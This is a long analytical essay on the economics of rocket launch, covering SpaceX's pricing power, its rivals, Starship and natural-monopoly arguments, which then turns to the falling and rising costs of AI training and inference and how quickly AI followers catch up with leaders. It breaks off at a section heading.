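A high launch price benefits anyone who wants to sell launches. Suppose a third launcher enters the market and can fly twice at a cost of 1.5 per flight. It could cover fixed costs of up to 8.2 if the leader owns a network, but only 4.9 if it doesn't. In the network case, its entry lowers the price from 6.06 to 5.61, which is still well above its cost per flight.

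A newcomer with unlimited capacity would gain nothing from the leader's ownership of a network. It would undercut the rival and force the price down to 2, the rival's cost, whether or not the leader owned one. The leader's ownership therefore helps small launchers enter, but not those with unlimited capacity, which would lower prices most.

A new satellite network has to pay the high launch price and compete with the leader's enlarged network. If it has the same costs as the existing independent network, it could cover fixed costs of up to 5.1 when all firms are independent. When the leader owns a network, the newcomer could cover only 0.1, so almost any fixed cost would keep it out. Rao suggests that, as a result, high prices could attract a succession of new rocket companies that never find enough customers to grow.

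### Simpler explanations

Launch prices did not fall with costs even before Starlink existed. Falcon 9 had flown four times by the end of 2012 and about 65 times by the end of 2018, which at NASA's slope would have cut its cost by almost half. Over those six years, the list price rose from $54 million to about $62 million. SpaceX only began launching Starlink satellites in bulk in 2019, so it could not have been holding launches back for them. But it had a long backlog of orders for much of those six years, so scarce capacity could still have kept the price up.

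Scarcity does not explain why SpaceX kept its list price at $62 million through 2021, because the company ran short of payloads in 2019 and could have cut prices to fill idle rockets.

A lack of strong competition explains both periods. A company with the cheapest rocket only has to charge less than the next cheapest supplier, so its price depends on that supplier's cost, not its own. *Pentagon contract figures show ULA's Vulcan rocket is getting more expensive* puts one batch of SpaceX's American military launches at an average of $143 million each, against $214 million for ULA's. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because four of SpaceX's five launches use the larger Falcon Heavy, as Briefly notes in its summary of the article. Even so, SpaceX could have raised its prices considerably and remained the cheaper supplier.

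SpaceX has recently been the only company able to bid for NASA's largest missions, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025). ULA's older rockets had retired or were fully booked, and Vulcan was late.

SpaceX would also gain little from cutting prices unless that brought in many more customers. A launch that costs SpaceX $28 million earns it $42 million when sold for $70 million but only $17 million when sold for $45 million, so at the lower price it would have to sell about two and a half times as many launches to make the same profit. It flew 43 non-Starlink missions in 2025 and would need about 106. NASA and the Pentagon, which plan missions around their needs, are unlikely to buy the extra 63.

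SpaceX attributes its price rises to inflation, according to *Reusable rockets are here, so why is NASA paying more*. Inflation fits the increases since 2022, but it cannot explain why savings from experience and reuse did not lower the real price.

Rao's model may still describe the years since 2022 better than the earlier ones, because by then Starlink could use almost every launch SpaceX had to spare. But it treats every launch as the same product, even though NASA's costs fell for cargo flights and rose for science missions over overlapping periods. The effect of common ownership on the price also depends on which outside customers get the few launches the leader sells. Rao assumes that they go to the customers who value them most, and notes that a different rule could change the size of the effect or even its direction.

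The model is also static, so it cannot include the incentive to bid low to gain experience, which launchers have in Su and colleagues' model. That omission probably matters less for SpaceX than for its rivals, since Starlink gives SpaceX experience without the need to attract outside customers.

Falcon 9's price has gone up so far, but how it changes over the next few years should help distinguish between these explanations. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that SpaceX deliberately planned fewer launches for 2026, about 145. As Starlink moves to Starship, Falcon 9 launches should become less scarce. If scarcity was holding the price up, the price should then fall, unless SpaceX shrinks the Falcon 9 fleet as quickly as Starlink stops using it. If weak competition was responsible, the price should stay high until another company can offer a reliable and cheaper rocket.

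### What Starship might cost a customer

Rao developed his model from a 2025 report he wrote with Thomas Colvin, *Opportunity Costs Drive the Market Price of Starship Launches*. They argued that as long as flights are scarce, Starship's price will depend on how much SpaceX could earn by using the flight for Starlink instead. On that view, Starship launches become more expensive for other customers as Starlink becomes more profitable.

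Rational Futures, the consultancy that published the report, expects SpaceX to charge little less than its best competitor, according to *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, which gives about $70 million for Blue Origin's New Glenn. One known contract is for more than that. Voyager Technologies has disclosed that it will pay $90 million to launch its Starlab space station on a Starship in 2029, according to AllMind AI's *How Much Will a SpaceX Starship Launch Cost?*

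Starship should be able to carry much more, however. If it reaches its target of 100 tonnes to low orbit, a customer that fills it for $90 million would pay $900 per kilogram. New Glenn would cost about $1,560 per kilogram at its advertised capacity of 45 tonnes, and Falcon 9 about $4,700 at the load of a typical Starlink flight. The Voyager price is close to the $1,000 per kilogram that Terzi and Nicoli give as Starship's likely initial cost, so it may include little profit at first. If the cost per flight then falls while the price stays at $90 million, SpaceX's profit per flight will grow, as it did with Falcon 9.

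Prices could fall further if SpaceX ends up with more Starship flights than it can use. Metzger (2023) argues in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* that propellant from the Moon could find buyers even if it cost more than propellant launched from Earth, because it would free rockets for more valuable cargo. He adds that this benefit may not matter to SpaceX for some time, since the company expects a glut of launch capacity. But Kasaboski (2026), in the industry forecast *SpaceX's Starship*, expects the rocket to raise launch rates and lower prices less than satellite companies anticipate, which would leave many of them in serious financial difficulty.

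A glut of launch capacity would remove the price floor set by Starlink's profits, but it would not by itself bring the price down to cost. Dinkin's *How low can launch costs go?* notes that as long as demand at a price near cost far exceeds supply, ticket prices reflect what passengers will pay. Even with flights to spare, SpaceX would have little reason to charge much less than New Glenn until a rival could match Starship's costs.

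## What keeps other launch providers in business

SpaceX's two main American rivals could not use their new rockets normally for most of 2026. The military stopped flying satellites on ULA's Vulcan in February, after part of a strap-on booster failed, and Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in May. Both companies still have billions of dollars in orders, largely because governments and rival satellite networks will pay extra to avoid depending on SpaceX.

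### States that pay for their own rockets

European governments paid to develop Ariane 6, and in November 2023 they agreed to spend up to €340 million a year to keep it flying. The support would come to about €36 million per flight at the nine or ten flights a year Arianespace is aiming for, but the rocket flew only four times in 2025. Europe pays mainly so that it can launch its own satellites without depending on others. That reason has changed little since the 1970s, and it became stronger after Europe spent a year buying launches from SpaceX for its navigation satellites.

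European governments are also trying to create competitors to Ariane's makers. In November 2025 they pledged about €900 million to a programme for small private launch companies, which must raise some of the money themselves, as SpaceX did under COTS. Isar Aerospace, a German company in the programme, lost its first rocket about half a minute after lift-off in March 2025.

India and Japan keep launching rockets because their governments want to launch their own satellites whatever the market offers. India flew five times in 2025 and Japan four. India's PSLV rocket failed in May 2025 and again in January 2026, and Japan's H3 lost a navigation satellite in December 2025. A private company with this record would struggle to find customers. Russia has lost its Western customers but still flew 17 times in 2025, mostly for its own military and its space station crews.

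State support keeps these rockets in service without making them cheap. In the model by Su and colleagues, a rocket's cost depends on how often it has flown recently, so one that flies four times a year costs about 2.4 times as much per launch as an otherwise identical one that flies 165 times.

### China's state and private launchers

China is the only country whose launch industry comes close to SpaceX in scale. Its government buys no foreign launches, and American export law keeps most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, so China and SpaceX compete for few of the same customers.

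The Chinese government now wants private companies to share the work. According to Global Times' *China’s CERES-2 rocket returns to flight, placing four satellites into orbit* (2026), the national space agency counts 50 of the country's 2025 launches, or 54%, as commercial. Only 25 of those used commercial rockets and the rest flew on state rockets, so the 54% is a better measure of who ordered the launches than of who built the rockets. The agency has promised private companies wider access to its tracking stations and test equipment.

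Satellite internet could give these companies the steady demand that Starlink gives SpaceX. China's two largest planned networks, Guowang and Qianfan, would have about 28,000 satellites between them. In September 2026 a private company, LandSpace, launched ten Qianfan satellites on its Zhuque-2E rocket. Global Times' *Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* calls this the first time a private Chinese rocket had helped build a large internet network. The previous 18 batches of Qianfan satellites had all launched on state rockets.

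China's first recovery of a booster also came from the state industry. On 10 July 2026, CASC launched its new Long March 10B from Hainan and recovered the booster on the rocket's first flight. Attempts to land two other Chinese rockets upright had failed in December 2025, according to PTI's *China Achieves First Controlled Recovery Of Reusable Rocket Booster After Spacex* (2026).

The booster came down over a ship carrying a grid of tensioned cables. Hooks on the booster caught the cables as the engines shut down, leaving it hanging. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), this reduces the payload lost to recovery because the booster needs no landing legs and does not have to fly back to shore. CASC has not said how much payload it saves. In the earlier illustration, lowering the payload loss from 30% to 20% would cut the break-even point from 2.25 flights to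 1.6.

The Long March 10B can lift about 16 tonnes to low orbit, slightly less than Falcon 9. CASC planned to fly a recovered booster again by the end of 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much work a booster needs between flights until CASC has reflown boosters repeatedly.

### How the American military divides its launches

The Pentagon deliberately buys launches from more than one company. In April 2025, the Space Force awarded three companies contracts for 54 missions under Lane 2 of National Security Space Launch Phase 3, the part of its current programme that covers the most demanding missions.

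| Company | Missions | Share of missions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52% | $5.9bn |
| ULA | 19 | 35% | $5.4bn |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13% | $2.4bn |

The three values add up to $13.7 billion, slightly more than the $13.5 billion Albon (2025) reports in *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*. SpaceX's missions average about $210 million each, ULA's $280 million and Blue Origin's $340 million. If SpaceX had flown all 54 at its own average, the total would have been $11.4 billion. By this rough measure, the government is paying about $2.3 billion extra to keep two other suppliers. The true premium could be larger or smaller, because the missions differ and SpaceX might have bid higher without competition.

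Lane 1 covers simpler missions. Companies compete for each order, and the Space Force plans to admit new ones every year. SatNews' *US Space Force Triples NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Capacity to $17B* (2026) puts the total for both lanes at $30 billion. Aviation Week's *Impulse Space, Relativity Join NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract* reported in July 2026 that the Space Force had admitted Impulse Space and Relativity, bringing Lane 1 to seven companies. Admission gives a company only the right to compete. SpaceX won all of the first Lane 1 orders, worth $734 million, in October 2024.

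Dividing the contracts also doesn't guarantee that several companies will fly. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six missions from Vulcan to SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). A nozzle on one of Vulcan's strap-on boosters had failed that February, the second nozzle problem in four flights, and the military had no date for Vulcan's return.

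The Space Force let ULA keep its contracts by exchanging its missions for later ones. This preserves ULA's revenue but postpones the flights it needs for practice, while SpaceX gains the experience.

The episode also shows the limits of the Pentagon's policy of having at least two suppliers. ULA has sold all its remaining Atlas V rockets, and New Glenn has not flown since April. If a fault had grounded Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy that autumn, the Pentagon would have had almost no other way to launch a large satellite at short notice.

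### Amazon's attempt to build a network without SpaceX

A company whose satellite network competes with Starlink has a commercial reason to avoid SpaceX, since every launch it buys there helps fund its competitor. Amazon, whose network is now called Amazon Leo, has done the most to support other launch companies. Of the 83 launches it booked in 2022, 38 were on Vulcan, up to 27 on New Glenn and 18 on Ariane 6.

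*Elon Musk's monopoly over the space race could 'choke' the sector* (Pringle, 2023) reports that some Amazon shareholders sued over these contracts, alleging that the company had passed over SpaceX because of the feud between Musk and Bezos. Amazon ordered three Falcon 9 launches that December and has since ordered more. Its American licence required it to launch half of its 3,236 satellites by July 2026. In January, it had fewer than 200 in orbit and asked for two more years, blaming a shortage of rockets.

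Vulcan and New Glenn account for as many as 65 of the 83 launches. Amazon's orders gave the rockets' makers a reason to expand their factories, but the delays have made Amazon more dependent on SpaceX.

### Ten years from the first landing to the second company

SpaceX had to find out whether an orbital booster could land and fly again at a reasonable cost. Its rivals know that it can, but none of them recovered one until almost ten years after SpaceX first did.

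| Rocket | Company | First booster recovery | Time after Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | SpaceX | December 2015 | – |
| New Glenn | Blue Origin | November 2025 | 9 years 11 months |
| Long March 10B | CASC | July 2026 | 10 years 7 months |
| Neutron | Rocket Lab | 2027 at the earliest | At least 11 years |

The newer rockets needed fewer flights to make a first landing. Falcon 9 first landed on its 20th flight, New Glenn on its second and Long March 10B on its first. Much of the ten-year gap therefore probably built up before the newer rockets flew, while companies doubted that reuse would pay or worked on new engines. A rival that has already built a reusable rocket may close the remaining gap faster.

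After its first booster landing, however, SpaceX took 15 months to refly a booster and did not launch more than 100 times in a year until 2024. If the rivals in the table take as long, none will reach that rate before the mid-2030s.

Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket has had repeated setbacks. It flew three times in 16 months, according to Wall's *Blue Origin announces 3rd stage for its powerful New Glenn rocket* (2026). The third flight left a communications satellite in the wrong orbit, making it a total loss. Blue Origin blamed a faulty oxygen valve for the explosion that followed during an engine test in May 2026. The next flight has slipped to January 2027, according to Engadget's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026).

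Blue Origin can survive such a gap because Bezos pays for much of its work and NASA needs the company. FOX 35 Orlando's *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* (2026) reports that more than 100 NASA teams are helping New Glenn return to flight, because the agency relies on Blue Origin for one of its Moon landers. Blue Origin is also building a second pad nearby, so another explosion would be less likely to stop all its launches.

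Customers are already booking launches on Rocket Lab's Neutron, which has yet to fly. It should lift about 13 tonnes to low orbit with booster recovery, compared with 0.3 tonnes for the company's small Electron rocket. Asianet Newsable's *RKLB Stock Sinks After-Hours On Q3 Earnings Miss* reports that Rocket Lab sold eight Neutron launches in the third quarter of 2026 for more than $515 million, bringing the total to 16. Rocket Lab raised the basic price from $55 million to $70 million, and new customers may have to wait until the 2030s.

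At $70 million, a fully loaded Neutron would cost about $5,400 per kilogram, more than the $4,700 for Falcon 9 with a typical Starlink load. Some customers evidently find SpaceX's launches too scarce, or value a second supplier enough to pay more for an untested rocket. Rao's model predicts such an opening for new launch companies. Rocket Lab also plans to use half of Neutron's capacity for its own services, which would give it captive demand like SpaceX's.

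Despite the queue, Neutron may not fly often at first. Rocket Lab found defects in a booster tank and had to build a replacement. After the first flight, it plans one launch in the first year, three in the second and five in the third, though it says demand is pushing it to go faster.

### Starship

SpaceX is trying to make the upper stage reusable too with Starship, which first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. One of the upper stage's six engines failed on the way up, so SpaceX cut the planned ten hours in space to three, according to WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026). The stage released 26 Starlink satellites and came down in the Pacific.

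On the next flight, in November, the upper stage circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's arms caught it. It was the first Starship upper stage recovered from orbit for reuse. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reports that the booster veered away from the tower and destroyed itself offshore. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, but it has yet to recover both stages from the same orbital flight.

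Starship's upper stage could still be expensive to reuse after SpaceX catches it, as the Shuttle's orbiter was after it landed. Starship will have a large cost advantage only if its heat shield and engines need much less work between flights than the orbiter's did. SpaceX also has to show that it can refuel Starship in orbit, which flights to the Moon require but Starlink launches do not.

If Starship works as planned, rivals that have just learned to recover boosters will again be a generation behind. SpaceX plans to spend $100 billion on a site in Louisiana with dozens of launch pads, and to begin launching from it in 2029.

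SpaceX's reliance on Starship also creates a weakness. Falcon 9 cannot carry the new V3 Starlink satellites, so a long grounding of Starship would stop SpaceX from launching them. SpaceX warned investors in a filing that delays to Starship would limit its growth. Falcon 9 could keep launching older Starlink models, but only if SpaceX keeps enough of the rockets and the production line for those satellites.

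### Orbits and radio frequencies

Starlink's growth also leaves less room for rival networks. A new network has to avoid interfering with existing ones that use the same frequencies, and has to steer its satellites clear of theirs. Wall's *Relive Starship's 1st-ever orbital flight with these epic SpaceX videos* puts the eventual number of new Starlink satellites at 100,000, more than twice the 42,000 that Marcuzzi and Terzi cite.

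SpaceX does not own these orbits, though, and it can lose part of its claim to the frequencies. International rules set deadlines for launching the satellites a network registers, and a network that misses them loses priority for the satellites it has not launched. American rules protect earlier networks from interference by later ones, but this protection ends after ten years. The deadlines favour a company that can launch thousands of satellites quickly, so Starship is valuable for its capacity as well as for cheaper launches.

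SpaceX's hold on frequencies for mobile phones is firmer. In 2025 it agreed to pay about $17 billion for licences belonging to EchoStar, another satellite operator. A competitor can launch into a nearby orbit but cannot use those frequencies without permission.

### The comparison with the East India Companies

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the chartered companies that carried Europe's sea trade with Asia. The charter England's East India Company received in 1600 gave it the power to make treaties, govern territory and wage war. The company became so important to public finances that leading politicians thought its collapse would ruin the empire. When Parliament voted down a proposal to bring the company under state control, nearly a quarter of members held company stock.

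Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that rivalry between states protected these companies from regulation. Each government feared that restraining its own company would shift trade to a rival country's company, so it waited until a crisis forced it to act. Britain first put a government-appointed governor-general over the East India Company's Indian territories in 1773, and took full control only in 1858. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect the American government to be similarly reluctant to restrain SpaceX while the United States competes with China.

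They also say SpaceX has structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the ability to set the conditions under which others must operate. In 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carried American astronauts to the space station. Musk soon backed down, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to take over.

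The market share figures support only part of the comparison. Marcuzzi and Terzi find that Portugal's share of the Cape route peaked in the 1570s, the Dutch company's in the 1710s and the French company's in the 1750s. The lead changed hands, and several national companies sailed the route at once for much of this period. That looks more like SpaceX and CASC each dominating at home than one company controlling all access to orbit.

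Marcuzzi and Terzi's peak figure for the English company, from the 1820s, is also hard to compare with SpaceX's four-fifths of the mass launched worldwide. It is the company's share of British trade with Asia, while the other companies' figures are shares of all European shipping round the Cape. Marcuzzi and Terzi treat it as an upper bound because the company had already lost its Indian trade monopoly in 1813.

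The law is different too. A charter usually barred other merchants of the same country from the trade, whereas any American company may apply to launch a rocket. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for supervising its own companies. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that space lacks effective law because no international body can enforce the treaty, but SpaceX still needs an American licence for its commercial launches. American officials can therefore stop a rocket before it takes off, whereas a ship's captain could be out of London's reach for months.

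Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. Their concern is that a company can still gain power over its own government.

Rivalry with China may discourage regulation, but the United States accepted a launch monopoly without that pressure. When it allowed the merger that created ULA, China was launching only five or six times a year, and the Pentagon supported the merger mainly for reliability. Since then the government has spent billions of dollars supporting alternatives to SpaceX, even as competition with China has grown. This fits Marcuzzi and Terzi's recommendation to reduce dependence on the leading company without making it less competitive. They also propose a government representative on the company's board and perhaps a minority public stake.

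### Natural monopoly or temporary lead

Pringle reports that at a conference in September 2023, Tory Bruno, then head of ULA, said he did not think SpaceX was a monopoly and did not plan to let it become one. Tom Ochinero, a SpaceX vice-president, pointed out that the company launched satellites for Starlink's competitors and had sometimes moved its own flights to make room for them. Vikram Nidamaluri, a banker at Lazard, was more worried, because other companies were adding capacity too slowly.

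Bruno and Ochinero were right that customers had other suppliers, though both had an interest in saying so. Nidamaluri's concern about timing has held up better. SpaceX's share of launches rose from 43% that year to 51% in 2025, and ULA's replacement rocket is out of military service. (Bruno has since moved to Blue Origin.) A company can also have power over prices without being the only supplier, as Falcon 9's price history suggests.

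Launch is a natural monopoly if one company can fly all the rockets for less than two or more could. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $28 million, as one of its directors said in 2020, and another company takes half of its 165 annual flights. If costs follow an 85% learning curve, each company would have half the experience and spend about $33 million per launch. A second set of launch sites and permanent staff, at the invented $500 million a year used earlier, would add another $3 million per flight. Together, the two companies would spend about 28% more than SpaceX alone to fly the same number of rockets.

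By that estimate, one company can supply launches more cheaply than two, but outside customers could still be better off with competition. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million, so if a second company brought the price down towards $36 million, customers would save far more than the cost of duplication.

A cost advantage from experience may not last, either. If only the total number of past flights mattered, a rival that matched SpaceX's 165 launches a year for three years would still have costs about 23% higher than SpaceX's. If half of know-how is lost each year, as Su and colleagues assume, the difference would be about 3%. What SpaceX learned a decade ago would then matter little, and a rival would mainly need to fly often enough to keep in practice.

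Finding those flights is the harder problem. In 2025, SpaceX launched 2,225 tonnes and all other providers launched 487. If SpaceX's total stayed the same, the others would have to launch 4.6 times as much to bring its share down to half. The extra mass would fill about 109 Long March 10B rockets a year. China's planned networks could create demand on that scale, and its government has reason to pay for them, but most of those launches would be closed to American and European companies.

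Others can copy SpaceX's technology, so its lead looks temporary, but it could easily last into the mid-2030s. China is the most likely to end it, by building a second large launch industry that mainly serves its own satellites. Customers outside China would notice little difference until New Glenn, Neutron or another rocket open to them flies often enough to compete on price.

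## Which AI costs fall, which rise, and how quickly rivals catch up

After SpaceX landed a booster, its rivals took about ten years to recover one. AI companies catch up much faster. In 2026 the best freely downloadable models matched the best models of four to ten months earlier, depending on the test. Matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper, but the cost of building the world's best model is still rising. People often fail to distinguish between these when they talk about "falling AI costs".

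A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, costs money to train and to run. To train it, a developer runs text and practice problems through thousands of chips to set the model's internal numbers, or weights. Running the finished model, known as inference, costs a little for each request. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one.

### The price of a given level of capability

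In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Customers gained mainly because new models did more for a similar price. Zhu used scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) to place 782 models on one capability scale, and estimated that the price per token of a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. That price did not fall between January and July 2026.

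*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but show no steady decline for developers' flagship models.

Estimates for the cheapest way to get a given result are much higher. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, and then fitted

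log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit function stretches out differences between scores near 0% or 100%. The price of a fixed score changes by a factor of e^b₂ each year. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and found that the price fell five- to tenfold a year. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 study Zhu summarises, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year.

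| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, whole market | January 2025–July 2026 | 40% |
| Du | Price per token, cheapest class of models | 2020–2026 | 47% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest price of a given benchmark score | April 2024–November 2025 | 80–90% |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | 92% |

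The estimates differ partly because they describe different customers. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gains far more than the market as a whole. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of two. The rate also depends on the level of capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

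Cheaper tokens also don't guarantee cheaper work, because many recent models reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. But he had token counts from only one summer, which he applied to earlier months, and they covered just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so his result can't refute theirs. Gundlach and colleagues used the number of tokens each model actually used, so their study is better evidence that tasks became cheaper, at least until late 2025.

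All these capability-adjusted estimates could be too high if newer models saw the test questions during training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of his three statistical methods.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold saving a year to algorithms, meaning better training, model design and software. To estimate this, they looked only at open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, because competition between hosting companies should keep prices close to running costs. They then divided out the falling price of hardware.

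### The cost of reaching the frontier

The best available model has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost has risen three- to eighteenfold a year, because frontier models have grown larger and use more tokens. About half of the improvement on the GPQA Diamond benchmark coincided with higher spending per question. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

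The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods leave developers with a lasting increase in the cost of running models, since they improve models largely by making them produce longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Both claims can be true, because a task that needs this year's best model may be expensive now and cheap in two years, by which time customers may want harder tasks done.

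Training costs have also risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 24 times as many in 28 months, or almost four times as many each year. The later estimates are speculative, and the trend is uneven. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, is only about three times its figure for GPT-4.

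The computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months as of 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Developing a leading model costs several billion dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the world's installed capacity of AI chips doubles about every seven months, and that frontier developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

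Launch needed far less capital than AI does. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion, about 19 times the $400 million it had spent developing the first Falcon 9.

### What a follower pays

SpaceX's rivals could watch its landings but had to practice landing rockets themselves. In AI, other developers also get much of the saving from better methods and hardware, because they can read published methods, hire people who worked on earlier models, and buy newer chips that do more for the same money.

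A simple formula describes the effect. Suppose that a leader spends C on training a model, that training becomes more efficient by a factor of g each year, and that a follower trains an equally capable model t years later. The follower's cost is

C × g^(−t)

The table applies this to a $1 billion training run.

| Delay | Follower's cost if g = 3 | Follower's cost if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $690m | $400m |
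| 6 months | $580m | $250m |
| 1 year | $330m | $63m |
| 2 years | $110m | $4m |

A g of about 3 has some support. Goldstein and Salib cite a finding that the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a similar, threefold gain, but for running models rather than training them. A g of 16 is far above both estimates and is included to show how much depends on the rate.

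V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides a rough check. It was released 21 months after GPT-4 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about a sixth of the computation. At g = 2.8, the computation needed should fall to almost exactly a sixth in 21 months. V3 also scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capability, so the true gain was larger. The training cost fell about twentyfold, from $100 million for GPT-4 to a little over $5 million for V3, but DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that led to the final training run.

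Other companies' research and cheaper chips reduce an AI follower's costs even while it produces nothing, whereas under Wright's law a launch company's costs fall only as it produces more.

Copying a specific model can save more computation than general progress does. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests four months later. At g = 3, general progress over four months should save about 30% of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Knowing that something works can be a large part of what helps a rival catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

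Followers can also train directly on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation could cut the computation needed for broad capabilities several-fold. A distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, against 72% for R1, but a version with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

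### Secrets, scarce chips and a moving frontier

The formula wrongly assumes that followers learn everything the leader knows. Leading American developers now publish few of their methods, so followers have to rediscover them through experiments. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. A follower that saves half the cost of the final run may still have to pay for most of the research. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff, and can apply what they learn with far more chips.

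Chips can become more expensive. Rents for Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old chip, rose in 2026 because demand had outgrown supply, according to Second Thoughts. If a shortage raised the price of computation by 50%, the follower in the six-month example would pay about $870 million instead of $580 million. American export controls also prevent Chinese developers from freely buying the best chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

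The frontier also keeps moving while the follower trains. A final run can take three months, and by the time it ends the leader may have released something better. Suppose that the leader's spending grows by a factor of h each year. A follower that always stays t years behind has to match the model the leader trained t years ago, which cost less than the leader's current one. Relative to the leader's current spending C, the follower pays

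C × (g × h)^(−t)

If the cost of a fixed capability halves every eight months while the cost of the largest runs doubles every eight months, g and h are both about 2.8 and their product is 8. A follower six months behind a leader that is spending $1 billion then pays about $350 million. A year later, staying six months behind costs $1 billion. Each old model gets cheaper to match, but the cost of staying six months behind rises as fast as the leader's spending.

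The follower may also struggle to earn that money back, even though a cheap training run makes it easier to enter the market. If it releases its weights, any hosting company can sell access to the model without paying for its training. If it keeps them private, other followers will still soon offer something similar.

### The natural monopoly argument

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training is a large fixed cost, and each later request costs little. He added that the developer with the most users collects the most data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users.

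The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined the same problem of market concentration, as did RAND, an American research institute, in a 2024 assessment. Goldstein and Salib note that this work came before DeepSeek's cheap models and the shift to reasoning models.

Goldstein and Salib reply that followers can enter cheaply because training costs fall so fast. They compare AI to an imaginary railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A rival could lay a second track a few years after the first for a small fraction of the price, so the first company would not have the route to itself for long. They also point out that a model's performance rises slowly with training computation, so a follower with much less computation can still produce a model almost as good.

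Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that user data is nearly irrelevant to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method requires well-designed problems with answers that a computer can check. This weakens Narechania's point about users, but it also gives followers a new cost. Epoch AI thinks distillation is unlikely to replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so followers will probably have to build their own problems and run the training themselves.

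Goldstein and Salib's figures imply that two developers would spend more than one to serve the same market. Their example is a business with about $1 billion in training costs, $5 billion in inference costs and more than $10 billion in revenue. One developer would spend $6 billion, while two that each trained a model and split the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, or 17% more. This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, though a weaker one than launch, for which the similar estimate earlier was 28%. Goldstein and Salib accept that a second investment is partly wasteful. Their stronger point is that the market is large enough to pay for it, and that competition may produce improvements worth far more than the waste.

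The 17% depends heavily on what counts as a fixed cost. If each developer also needed $4 billion of research (an invented figure), one developer would spend $10 billion and two would spend $15 billion in total, or 50% more. Followers avoid some of that research by copying, so the extra spending from having a second developer depends on how much of the leader's work the follower can reuse.

AI models also differ more from one another than launches to the same orbit do. Some customers prefer one model for writing and another for code, and may pay for both even if one is better on average. New companies have been able to enter the market. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, and had plenty of money and chips, yet OpenAI and Anthropic became serious competitors.

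### How far behind the open models are

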